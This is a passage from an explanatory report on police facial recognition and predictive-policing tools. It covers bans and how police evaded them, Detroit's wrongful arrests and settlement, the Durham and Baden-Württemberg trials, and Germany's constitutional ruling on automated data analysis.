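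Two San Francisco officers broke the ban in its first two years by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches on suspects' pictures. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the city's supervisors about four requests, made in May 2020 and June 2021. Three went to a regional intelligence center that serves state and local police, and one went to the police in neighboring Daly City. None produced a match. MacMillan (2024), writing in The Washington Post, counted five searches, probably because one request included pictures from two crimes.

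The department did not train anyone on the ban until September 2020, 14 months after it took effect. That may explain the first requests, but the later ones came five months after the bulletin. A spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance. The city did not penalize the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined the officers. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors recorded the requests in a resolution that noted the department's plans for better training.

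Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, described a less direct method. He said San Francisco police sent other agencies fliers with pictures of suspects, which those agencies could run through their own software before replying with a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But the regional center did supply a face match in a 2020 gun case, though police said they had neither requested the match nor relied on it. The center's director, Mike Sena, said his analysts always pass on such leads. The exemption for unrequested matches makes this kind of help hard to challenge, because an outsider would have to prove that the police had asked for it.

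Officers in Austin, Texas, got more out of having another department run their searches. The city council had banned facial recognition in June 2020, along with "information obtained" from it. EFF recommends the second ban to prevent this kind of outsourcing, but Austin officers still asked the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, to run searches for them. The Leander police subscribed to Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of images taken from social media and other websites.

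MacMillan found at least 13 cases in which Leander police sent results to Austin police. In at least six of them, between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers had explicitly asked by email for a search. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with one another. Some of the searches appeared to identify suspects, including two men who were awaiting trial when the story ran. Austin's police department said it had never authorized the searches and would review them.

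Clearview had its own reason to dislike this arrangement, since a department that can borrow a neighbor's account has less need to buy one. The company prohibits customers from sharing access. In 2023 its chief executive told them it would restrict a feature for exporting results, partly because sharing was hurting its business. The Leander officer apparently got around the restriction by pasting images into emails.

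The eighteen known searches in San Francisco and Austin are only a minimum. The San Francisco figure comes from the police, and the Austin figure comes from documents a reporter obtained. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. Biometric Update reported that Secure Justice, which also sued Oakland over its plate readers, filed a lawsuit in 2024 alleging that violations in San Francisco were more widespread than the police admitted.

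The Markup (2021) had already examined 17 bans and reported that police said they could still use facial recognition despite them. A city can forbid its own officers to request a search from an outside agency, but it has no authority over that agency.

### Proposition E

On March 5, 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, a ballot measure that left most of the facial recognition ban in place but weakened the law around it. It won 54.09 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Mission Local (2024) reported that one of the measure's main funders was Chris Larsen, a technology billionaire who had paid for a private camera network to help the police.

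| Police technology | Before Proposition E | From April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New surveillance technology | The board must approve a use policy first | Police can use it for a year before submitting a policy, then continue unless the board votes to stop them |
| Fixed public safety cameras | The Police Commission decides after a hearing | The police chief decides after a neighborhood meeting |
| Drones for pursuits and active investigations | Subject to the surveillance ordinance | Exempt from the ordinance |
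| Facial recognition on other city devices | Banned | Banned |

The one-year rule matters most for future technology. The 2019 law required the supervisors to approve a new system before police could use it. Police can now start without a vote and continue unless the supervisors act. By the time the board considers the system, detectives may already rely on it. A member of Breed's staff told the supervisors that the measure allowed "a one-year pilot period to experiment", according to Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*.

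Cabrera (2024), in *Implementation of Proposition E*, a memo from the city attorney's office, advised that the facial recognition ban does not apply to drones in vehicle pursuits. The measure's text, in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), extends the exemption to drones that assist with active criminal investigations. The rules for fixed cameras are less clear. The official ballot description stated that police could install cameras with facial recognition without approval from the board or the commission, whereas Cabrera's memo mentions only an exemption from the approval process. An exemption doesn't mean that police have used facial recognition on drones or fixed cameras.

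The board needs eight of its 11 votes to change the measure's rules on drones and other police policies, but from January 1, 2027, it will need only a simple majority. Cabrera advised that the board cannot amend the one-year rule at all, so supporters of the original law would probably have to go back to the voters to change it.

Recent pressure has mostly been to weaken San Francisco's surveillance law. In October 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed changes to it, which 48 Hills strongly opposed in *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that a large bill before the board in July 2026 also contained a provision that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology. EFF has defended residents' right to sue under the ordinance, arguing that officials seldom have the resources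 to police other officials. The section of the San Francisco Administrative Code that contains the ban lists no amendment after Proposition E. In October 2026 the Police Commission approved new drone rules that critics considered too weak on privacy, according to *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say* (Kafton, 2026).

### How many bans remain

Other cities quickly followed San Francisco. About 18 had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020. Five more did so in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Many of the laws, including those in Jackson, Mississippi, and Portland, Maine, date from the months after George Floyd's murder.

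In May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group that opposes facial recognition bans, counted them in 21 cities or counties and in Vermont. Counts differ because some include partial restrictions. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US*, for example, put the total in 2022 at about 20 cities and five states. Vermont's ban is no longer complete because the state amended it in 2021 to allow searches in child sex crime investigations.

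No comparable count for 2026 appears to exist. The bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Santa Cruz are still law, and there are probably about 20 local bans nationwide if few cities have changed their laws since 2024. Most of the early bans therefore seem to have survived the rise in crime that helped end New Orleans's ban. Bans have not spread much further, and the largest reversals happened in state legislatures.

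### Virginia and California

Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021 and lasted one year. Legislators passed it after police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach used Clearview without their city leaders' knowledge. It barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature first authorized it. State police could still use the technology and run searches for local departments, Metz reported. Local detectives could therefore still have a photograph searched by asking state police.

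The replacement law took effect in July 2022. It allows local police to run searches but not to monitor people in real time, and it requires departments to publish annual reports. A match cannot serve as probable cause in a warrant application, and misuse can be a misdemeanor. The software must score at least 98 percent for accuracy, with little variation between demographic groups, in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

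The accuracy rule offers limited assurance because NIST tests the algorithm, not a police department's own images or its review of the results. Washington State's law partly addresses this by requiring agencies to test the system in the conditions where they will use it.

California's 2019 ban on facial recognition on police body cameras and other mobile devices expired without a repeal vote, because state senators had added an end date of January 1, 2023. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the Senate in 2022, amid news coverage of organized shoplifting. Phil Ting, the assemblyman behind the ban, then proposed a bill to allow the technology with rules. His former ally, the American Civil Liberties Union, backed a rival bill that would have banned it on body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update. Neither bill became law.

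The end date gave opponents of California's moratorium a great advantage, because they only had to keep a majority from forming to extend it. Opponents of the bans in New Orleans and Virginia had to assemble a majority to remove them.

### The industry's case for rules

Technology groups have argued since 2019 that cities should regulate police facial recognition instead of banning it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said San Francisco's ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology". The foundation told Fortune (2019) that good oversight could ensure appropriate use.

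The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) makes the argument most fully. It treats a match as a lead that police must confirm with other evidence, like a tip from someone who recognizes a published photograph. On that view, a city can prevent wrongful arrests by controlling what officers do with a match, and a ban needlessly gives up useful leads.

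The association cites cases to support this. During the New Orleans ban, police had an image of a suspected serial rapist but identified him only later, through DNA, after another abduction and rape. In Northern Virginia, an eyewitness placed a man at a gang assault, but facial recognition and further investigation helped clear him by showing that he had been in jail elsewhere at the time. In a separate analysis for SDM, a security trade magazine, the association wrote that police around Washington, D.C., had used a shared system more than 14,000 times since 2017 and would lose it because its computers were in Virginia.

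These cases reasonably suggest that bans have drawbacks, but they do not show how large those drawbacks are. A search might not have identified the New Orleans suspect. The 14,000 figure is the total number of uses, without a breakdown of how many solved a crime or pointed to the wrong person.

The evidence on accuracy has become more favorable to the industry since the first bans. NIST found large improvements, and tests published by the Department of Homeland Security in 2022 showed little difference by skin tone or gender. But in the same month, the General Services Administration reported that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. More accurate software also does not address the objection that police should not be able to identify everyone on a street, which is why San Francisco's law does not depend on error rates.

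Companies had money at stake too. The association's members include Clearview, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, all of which sell face-matching technology to police. Clearview especially needed government customers after May 2022, when it settled a privacy lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main database to private companies in the United States.

In Virginia, developers had little say in the 2021 ban, and the next year their lobbyists brought proposals to replace it. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate who led the push for the ban, told Dave that the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country. The association's lobbyist promoted the resulting rules as the strictest in the nation. Both descriptions may be accurate, since strict rules that permit sales are far better for a vendor than a ban.

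### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Over four days in June 2020, about two weeks after George Floyd's death, three of the largest technology companies voluntarily gave up some of their facial recognition business, though each promised less than the headlines suggested.

IBM acted first and went furthest. On June 8 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. He also said IBM opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The phrase "general purpose" did not rule out systems built for a particular customer. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to develop a biometric matching platform for Britain's Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its commitment because the platform was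 not for mass surveillance.

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, on June 10, 2020. It said the year might give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. The moratorium covers police departments' use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. It does not cover Rekognition's other features. In early 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that planned to use Rekognition to review images and video for items such as weapons. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium.

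Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on June 11 that the company was not selling facial recognition to American police departments and would not do so until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed the technology. He did not mention federal agencies or police in other countries in that promise. In 2024 Microsoft changed its terms for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service to prohibit their use for facial recognition by or for American police departments.

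The Amazon and Microsoft commitments appeared to be in effect in 2024, while IBM had returned to police face matching by reading its own promise narrowly. This evidence does not show where the companies stand in December 2026. No outsider can enforce any of the three promises, and each company decides what its wording allows.

The pauses also had little effect on police, because these companies were not their main suppliers. Idemia and Motorola matched faces against government databases, and Clearview offered its own collection of images. By 2022 Clearview claimed more than 3,100 American agencies as customers, including the FBI. None of these three joined the pause, perhaps because a specialist that left the police market would lose much of its business.

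### Axon's ethics board and the Edmonton trial

Axon had more to lose from a pause, because it is the leading maker of police body cameras. In June 2019 its AI ethics board, a group of outside advisers with no power to block products, recommended against putting facial recognition on the cameras, largely because the technology was not reliable enough. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being but kept researching it. Most of the board resigned in 2022 over Axon's proposal for a drone armed with a Taser.

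Axon's restraint on face matching ended in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on its body cameras. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported that the watchlist held about 7,000 people, most of whom the police had flagged as high-risk.

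Accounts of the trial differ on whether the cameras would alert officers on duty. The Record reported that an acting superintendent said the cameras would alert police to people wanted for serious crimes. Biometric Update reported that officers would get no alerts on duty and that specialists would review the footage later. The second arrangement is much less risky for passers-by, since no officer can stop someone because of a false match, but it also reveals little about how officers would respond to alerts.

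The trial was due to finish at the end of December, but a fault stopped the matching for a week and police asked for three more weeks. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported in April 2026 that the algorithm came from Corsight AI, another specialist, and that it was unclear whether police had received the extension. It described the trial as over, although Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), published the same month, described it as continuing. Kate Robertson, a Citizen Lab researcher, called it probably the highest-risk police algorithm program she had seen in Canada.

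Barry Friedman, who chaired Axon's ethics board when it gave its advice in 2019, also criticized the trial, UNB reported. Edmonton's police had submitted a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner, and they said the city's police commission and a committee of police chiefs would review the trial's results before any further testing in 2026, according to the Municipal Information Network (2025).

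## Detroit: wrongful arrests and a settlement that kept the system

Facial recognition searches led Detroit police to arrest at least three innocent people. One of them, Robert Williams, sued, and the city settled in June 2024 by accepting strict rules on what police can do with a match. Unlike San Francisco, Detroit never banned the technology. Police kept it but now rarely use it. They ran 102 searches in 2023 and nine in 2025.

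The department bought its first facial recognition software in 2017 from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, for $1 million. BridgeDetroit reported in April 2026 that police then used it for nearly two years without a policy.

### How police came to arrest Robert Williams

In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's license photo of Williams as a possible match. Detroit police put Williams's picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a contractor who worked on theft prevention for Shinola. The contractor picked Williams. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the contractor had not been in the store that day and knew the thief only from the same poor video.

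A detective then applied for an arrest warrant and left out facts that would have warned the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), police did not check where Williams had been during the theft (he was driving home from work outside Detroit), interview people who were in the store, or collect fingerprints or DNA. WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020) describes how police arrested him on his front lawn in January 2020 while his wife and his daughters, aged two and five, watched. They held him for 30 hours. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

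The lineup added almost no evidence to the software's match. The software had searched for a face that resembled the one in the video, and the contractor, who had watched the same video, did much the same when choosing from six photographs. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this combination of match and lineup a "rigged lineup". Even a real eyewitness can pick the wrong person, because the software may have found someone who looks very much like the culprit.

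Police made similar errors with two other people. They misidentified Michael Oliver in 2019, even though he had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. The lead detective knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant but did not go back to ask them, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. A 2019 policy already prohibited arrests based only on a facial recognition match, but it did not protect Woodruff because police also had a lineup.

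### Accuracy and the size of the database

More accurate software reduces the risk of a false match, but a larger database increases it. Police often search millions of photographs, according to King (2024), in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, which Williams's lawyers commissioned. The expected number of false matches in one search is:

number of faces in the database × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the chance that the software identifies two different people as the same person. The following figures are hypothetical and assume that every comparison has the same, independent chance of error and that the culprit is not in the database.

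| | Smaller database | Larger database, better software |
|---|---|---|
| Faces searched | 500,000 | 50 million |
| False-match rate | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected false matches per search | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one false match | 39 percent | More than 99 percent |

The second system makes a tenth as many errors per comparison but searches a hundred times as many faces, so it produces ten times as many false matches. If the culprit were in the larger database and the software found him, detectives would have about six candidates, five of them innocent.

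Real searches can be less accurate than this, because blurry images raise the error rate and relatives resemble each other more than strangers do. Some systems also return the closest faces they can find, even if the resemblance is poor. A vendor can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but the software will then miss more of the people police are looking for.

### What the settlement requires

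The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 without admitting liability. The rules below come from the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), which includes the settlement and the attached police policies.

1. Police may search only a still image, and only to investigate a homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. They may take the still from a video, but they may not run the software on live or recorded video.
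2. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before detectives receive it as a lead. Their report includes the original image, any edits to it, and problems such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It also gives the date of the matching photo and the number of other photos of that person in the database. If the software picked one of those photos and passed over the rest, the match may be weak.
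3. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match connects the person to the crime.
4. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time. The lineup may not include the photo that the software found, and the officer may not mention facial recognition. Witnesses record how confident they are.
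5. Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the strength of a match and a lineup alone. They need further independent evidence, such as DNA or cellphone data, and written approval from two commanders.
6. If a case leads to charges, the detective must give prosecutors the facial recognition reports, whatever part the search played. Defense lawyers may then be able to obtain them.
7. Officers receive training on the rules every year. Detectives in units that use facial recognition also learn how it works, what makes it fail, and that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin.
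8. Within 180 days, the department must audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. If it finds a case with no independent evidence beyond a match and a lineup, it must tell the prosecutor.
9. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then police may not propose weaker rules, and they must show any proposed changes to the ACLU's Michigan branch.

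The settlement's most important change is to lineups. The 2019 policy already limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and treated a match only as a lead, but detectives could still satisfy the policy by showing the match to a witness. They now need evidence before holding a lineup and more evidence after it, and either requirement would have stopped the case against Williams.

The audit rule is weaker because the department has to notify the prosecutor but not the person it arrested. Someone who pleaded guilty might never learn about the false match unless the prosecutor told them.

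### Search numbers and compliance

Detroit publishes more about its searches than most cities do. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), a presentation to the civilian board that oversees the police. Later figures come from the department's weekly reports. BridgeDetroit took the 2020 figures from a report to the board.

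| Period | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025, to December 28 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to April 5 | 1 | 1 |

The nine searches in 2025 involved three murders, three robberies and three aggravated assaults, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). All nine images showed Black men. In 2023, 97 of the 102 people in the images were Black. The software has historically been least accurate for Black people, so any difference in accuracy by skin color affects almost everyone in the images.

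The department attributes the decline to the new policies, which it put into practice in August 2024. The policies probably explain much of it, since a detective who already has independent evidence against a suspect has less need for a search. But the decline began earlier. Even if police had run all 27 of the 2024 searches before the settlement took effect in late June, that would have been only about half the 2023 rate. Woodruff's lawsuit had already prompted the department to revise its procedures in 2023.

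Evidence of compliance comes mainly from the police. Their reports list no searches that violated policy in 2025, and the *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists none through April 5. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had finished the audit of past cases but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Without those findings, the public cannot tell how many other people police arrested based on a facial recognition match and a lineup.

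The settlement seems to have cost vendors little. The department said it had spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022, after spending about $2.4 million. Detroit has an agreement with the Michigan State Police for searches, and the state system also serves other local departments, which the settlement does not bind. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, said the same problems were appearing across the state.

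### Why the lawsuit led to new rules and not a ban

Williams filed a complaint in June 2020 asking the city of Detroit to give up facial recognition, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* (2020). When he settled four years later, he welcomed the safeguards but said he would still prefer that police gave up the technology completely, ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reported.

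Williams's legal claims gave him limited means of forcing the city to stop using facial recognition. His main claim was that police had arrested him without probable cause (enough evidence to justify an arrest). A judge could agree and still let police use a match to start an investigation. He also argued that the technology's higher error rate for Black people violated Michigan's discrimination law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. That claim came closer to challenging the tool itself, but the case settled before a trial could test it.

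A settlement also needs the defendant's consent. Pasco County's sheriff could promise not to bring back his list because he had already largely abandoned it, but Detroit wanted to keep using facial recognition, which its leaders had repeatedly defended. Metro Times reported that residents asked the police board to ban the technology less than a year before Williams's arrest, but the board and Mayor Mike Duggan supported its use. In September 2020, when at least two wrongful arrests were public knowledge, the city council approved a contract to maintain the software, according to WCMU's *Use of facial recognition approved by City of Detroit* (2020). Campaigners had no council majority for a ban, so the lawsuit was their best leverage.

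The rules nevertheless achieved much of what a ban would have. Wadood was glad that searches had fallen but said the number "should be zero". Without a ban, Detroit can increase its searches whenever it likes within the rules, and can ask its police board to loosen those rules after June 2028.

### Does facial recognition reduce violent crime?

Detroit's police argue that facial recognition searches provide leads in serious cases that might otherwise have none. James White, the police chief in 2023, said the software had worked as designed in Woodruff's case and blamed the lineup. After Williams's arrest, Duggan similarly said that abandoning facial recognition would be like giving up DNA evidence because a detective and a prosecutor had mishandled it in one case, according to WDET's *Duggan Defends Facial Recognition Tech After Detroit Police Misidentify Black Man*.

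They have a point, because ordinary police work would have cleared all three people. But the DNA comparison is too generous to facial recognition. A good DNA profile usually identifies a person far more reliably than a face in a blurry still, so a careless detective using DNA is less likely to end up with the wrong person. The department also told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often a search had led to an arrest or conviction, so after nine years it cannot show how many serious crimes the technology has helped solve.

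The main statistical evidence for a benefit comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues. They studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because police departments adopted facial recognition in different years, they could compare the change in crime after a city adopted it with the change over the same period in cities that had not (a method called difference-in-differences). For example, if homicides fell by 10 percent in cities that adopted the technology and 4 percent in those that had not, the estimated effect would be a 6-point reduction.

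Johnson's team found that adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and felony violence, especially in cities that adopted early, and found no sign that it increased racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses. The design is much better than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for lasting differences between cities and for national trends.

The study cannot rule out the effects of other simultaneous changes. A department that buys facial recognition may also be adding cameras, analysts or detectives, any of which could reduce violence. Adoption is also a crude measure, since one city may run thousands of searches and another only a few. In one year, Detroit's searches amounted to about 1 percent of its violent crimes, according to BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition*. Searches that rare could noticeably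 lower a city's homicide rate only if they caught a few very violent people or deterred many others. The study is a reason to take the police argument seriously, but it does not establish that the searches themselves reduced violence.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and associated the technology with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for White people. Because the study covers a single year, its results are more likely to reflect differences between the cities that existed before they adopted the technology. In a University of Chicago thesis, Gao found no correlation between Chicago's use of facial recognition and homicide, assault or robbery, although motor vehicle theft was lower when use was higher.

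### Wrongful arrests outside Detroit

By April 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14 people across the country whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because many defendants never learn that a search led police to them. At least 15 states now restrict or regulate the technology, and New Jersey requires that defendants be told about a search.

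The longest detention among the recent cases began in July 2025, when US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used facial recognition to link her to a crime there. She spent six months in jail and is seeking $10 million from the city and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as probable cause and had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

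A Florida man sued several law enforcement agencies in June 2026 (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). A lawsuit against the Reno police in Nevada concerns a match from a private security system, and the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026).

The clearest statement from a judge so far comes from a Kentucky case. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 US District Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*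 (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not bind other courts, but it could still affect officers well outside Florence. According to the complaint, Florence's policy treated a match as only a lead, as Detroit's did when police arrested Woodruff. A detective who ignores such a policy might now have to defend that decision in court and possibly pay damages.

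## Germany, England and the European Union: trials, courts and an EU-wide prohibition

The American decisions described so far each applied to a single city, county or state. Germany's constitutional court set limits in 2023 on how police throughout the country may analyze data, and European Union law has banned one kind of crime prediction since February 2025. Neither the ruling nor the ban is known to have shut down a working system. Police in Germany and England chose to give up two prediction tools after using them for several years with small measured benefits.

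### Burglary alerts in Baden-Württemberg

Burglaries of German homes reached a long-term high of 167,136 in 2015. That October, police in the state of Baden-Württemberg began testing PRECOBS, a commercial place-based prediction program, around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. Like PredPol, it is based on the assumption that one burglary raises the chance of another nearby, but its method is simpler. The vendor searched several years of records for neighborhoods where repeat burglaries were common, and for details, such as the method of entry, that tended to precede them. When a new burglary fit the pattern, the software proposed an alert. If a police analyst accepted it, officers patrolled within 500 meters of the break-in for a week.

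The state police hired the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg to evaluate the first six months. The researchers found fewer repeat burglaries than usual in the riskiest areas, but without a control group they could not tell whether PRECOBS was responsible. In a survey, 62 percent of the officers who responded in Karlsruhe wanted to keep the software, compared with 41 percent in Stuttgart, where alerts were more frequent and often took officers away from other work.

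Police stopped using PRECOBS in December 2016, when the license ran out. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, say this was partly because the results were inconclusive and any effect was likely to be moderate. *Big Data bei der Polizei* (2017), by the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg), was harsher, summarizing the study as finding hardly any positive effects. By then the police had begun a second trial, which ran from August 2017 to June 2018.

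This time the researchers included an experiment in which a random draw decided whether local officers would receive each alert that an analyst had accepted. Officers who did not receive an alert worked as usual. After statistical adjustments, each alert that officers received was associated with 0.29 fewer burglaries in the surrounding circle. Alerts that police held back were followed by an average of 0.42 burglaries.

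The unadjusted figures are less encouraging:

| Type of alert | No further burglary when officers received the alert | No further burglary when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Generated automatically, inside a high-risk area | 82 percent | 67 percent |
| Created by an analyst, just outside one | 73 percent | 84 percent |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second was in the opposite direction from the intended effect. The adjustments also controlled for how much officers patrolled, which alerts are meant to change, so the 0.29 figure does not cleanly measure the effect of sending an alert. Stuttgart's police spent about 79 hours on each alert, so even if the figure is right, preventing one burglary took roughly 270 hours.

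Falling crime made the software harder to test and less necessary. Burglaries fell 30 percent across Germany between 2015 and 2017, and many other European countries had similar declines. In Baden-Württemberg they more than halved between 2014 and 2019, which the state's interior minister credited to good police work (Baden-Württemberg, 2020). Gerstner and Dohse's report came out five years after the second trial ended, too late to help the police decide promptly whether to keep PRECOBS.

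### Durham's risk tool

Durham's police built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. Custody officers used it to help decide which arrested people could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation program that let people avoid prosecution if they completed it. HART rated each person's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, and only those rated moderate were eligible.

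The model learned from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012 and used 34 predictors, mostly about past offending, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* explains that the developers' priority was to avoid rating a dangerous person as low risk. They therefore accepted more errors that overstated a person's risk, which could keep that person out of Checkpoint.

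A validation study tested HART on nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it. The model chose the correct category 62.8 percent of the time. Among people who turned out to be high risk, it was right for only 52.7 percent.

The more useful comparison is with the officers who would otherwise have decided alone. For people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017, officers recorded their own forecasts alongside HART's, and researchers checked two years later who had returned to custody. According to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), HART was right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers 52.2 percent. The gap was wider for forecasts of low risk, where HART was correct 78.8 percent of the time and officers 66.5 percent.

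Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* unfairly dismisses this as no better than flipping a coin. HART sorted people into three categories, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, objects more convincingly to the data. Durham bought neighborhood profiles from the credit-reporting company Experian, with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope", and fed them into the model. A 2017 study of HART had warned that using postcodes could create a feedback loop like the one critics feared in PredPol. The police assessed 12,200 people with HART, many more than once, and rated about 15 percent of the assessments high risk.

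Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, although Fair Trials puts the end in 2021. No court or regulator had ordered it to stop. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep updating the model to "comply with appropriate ethical and legal oversight and governance". If that explanation is accurate, oversight ended the tool indirectly, because compliance required more resources than a gain of 1.6 percentage points in accuracy justified.

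### The German court's ruling

Burglary alerts need only a few facts about recent crimes. Gotham, a program from Palantir, whose software New Orleans police used, can search far more. It links police databases with phone records, the contents of seized phones and possibly social media. *Predictive Policing* (Egbert and Krasmann, 2019) describes prediction software as growing gradually out of older police methods. Gotham fits that description, since detectives have always looked for links between people. But it finds them much faster, and its results can include people the police had no reason to investigate, such as someone who witnessed a car accident.

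Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, and in 2018 it passed a law allowing police to use the software. Police were soon running thousands of analyses a year on the state's version, hessenDATA. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but had not used it. GFF, a German civil liberties group that brings test cases, challenged both laws, and the court ruled on February 16, 2023.

The central issue in the case was the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the software interferes with this right in two ways. Police reuse information they may have collected for a different purpose. They also combine records to create new information, which can come close to a full profile of a person.

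The judges did not consider either of these unconstitutional in itself. They accepted that police face growing volumes of data and that the software could reveal planned crimes that officers would otherwise miss. But the more a law allows police to do, the stronger their reason for each analysis must be:

| What the law allows | What police need |
|---|---|
| Almost any data and any method, including AI | An "identifiable danger" to life, liberty or something of similar importance |
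| A less intrusive analysis, because the law limits the data and methods | An identifiable danger of a fairly serious crime, or weaker signs of a threat to something as important as life |
| Only what officers could find by hand given more time, or only the location of dangerous places | Respect for the purpose for which police collected the data may be enough |

An identifiable danger means that specific facts already point to a particular threat. Both states' laws belonged in the top row because they set almost no limits on data or methods. Yet they let police analyze data to prevent listed crimes without any such danger. The judges considered everything the laws would permit, even though software capable of unlimited analysis did not yet exist. PRECOBS, which only flags places, would probably belong in the bottom row.

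The court struck down Hamburg's unused provision but let Hesse keep using its own until September 30, 2023, at the latest, while it wrote a new one. In the meantime, Hesse's police could run an analysis only if they suspected that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, undercover officers and similar sources.

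### Palantir after the ruling

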